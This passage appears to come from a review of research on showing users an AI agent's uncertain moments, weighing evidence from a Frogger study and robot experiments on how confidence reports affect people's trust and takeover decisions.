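The argument for showing uncertainty is that people who see only an agent's consistent moments have no reason to expect trouble elsewhere. The Frogger study supports this for the high-vision agent. Viewers answered all four questions about it more accurately when they saw uncertain moments, alone or alongside certain ones, than when they saw only certain ones. The robot experiment adds behavioural evidence, since participants with simulation-based reports had fewer failures and took over more often when the robot reported low confidence.

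Showing people the moments when an agent is uncertain may lead them to conclude that it is generally incompetent. This happened with the optimized agent, which was rarely uncertain. A summary made entirely of its uncertain moments made it look worse than it was. The higher number of aborted missions in the robot experiment could be another sign of this, although ending some of those missions early may have been the right decision.

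The objection is strongest against warnings that don't show how common the uncertainty is, or that depend on a score with little connection to failure. The Hopper robot's Confidence score was near the bottom of its scale while the robot hopped almost perfectly, so a user who saw the score could easily lose justified trust. People also followed the random reports in the robot experiment, so they can't be relied on to notice a bad score when they have little other evidence.

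A designer has more reason to display a score that has predicted outcomes for the same agent and task than one that only measures the spread of the agent's actions. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (2026) warns that the stated confidence of language-model agents may mislead users, and proposes testing whether reliability estimates based on how consistently and predictably an agent has behaved would lead to better-calibrated trust. Consistency alone would not show that an agent is reliable, since it can repeat the same mistake every time. The studies would also need to record what people do with the estimate, because a user can give an accurate trust rating and still take over at the wrong moment.
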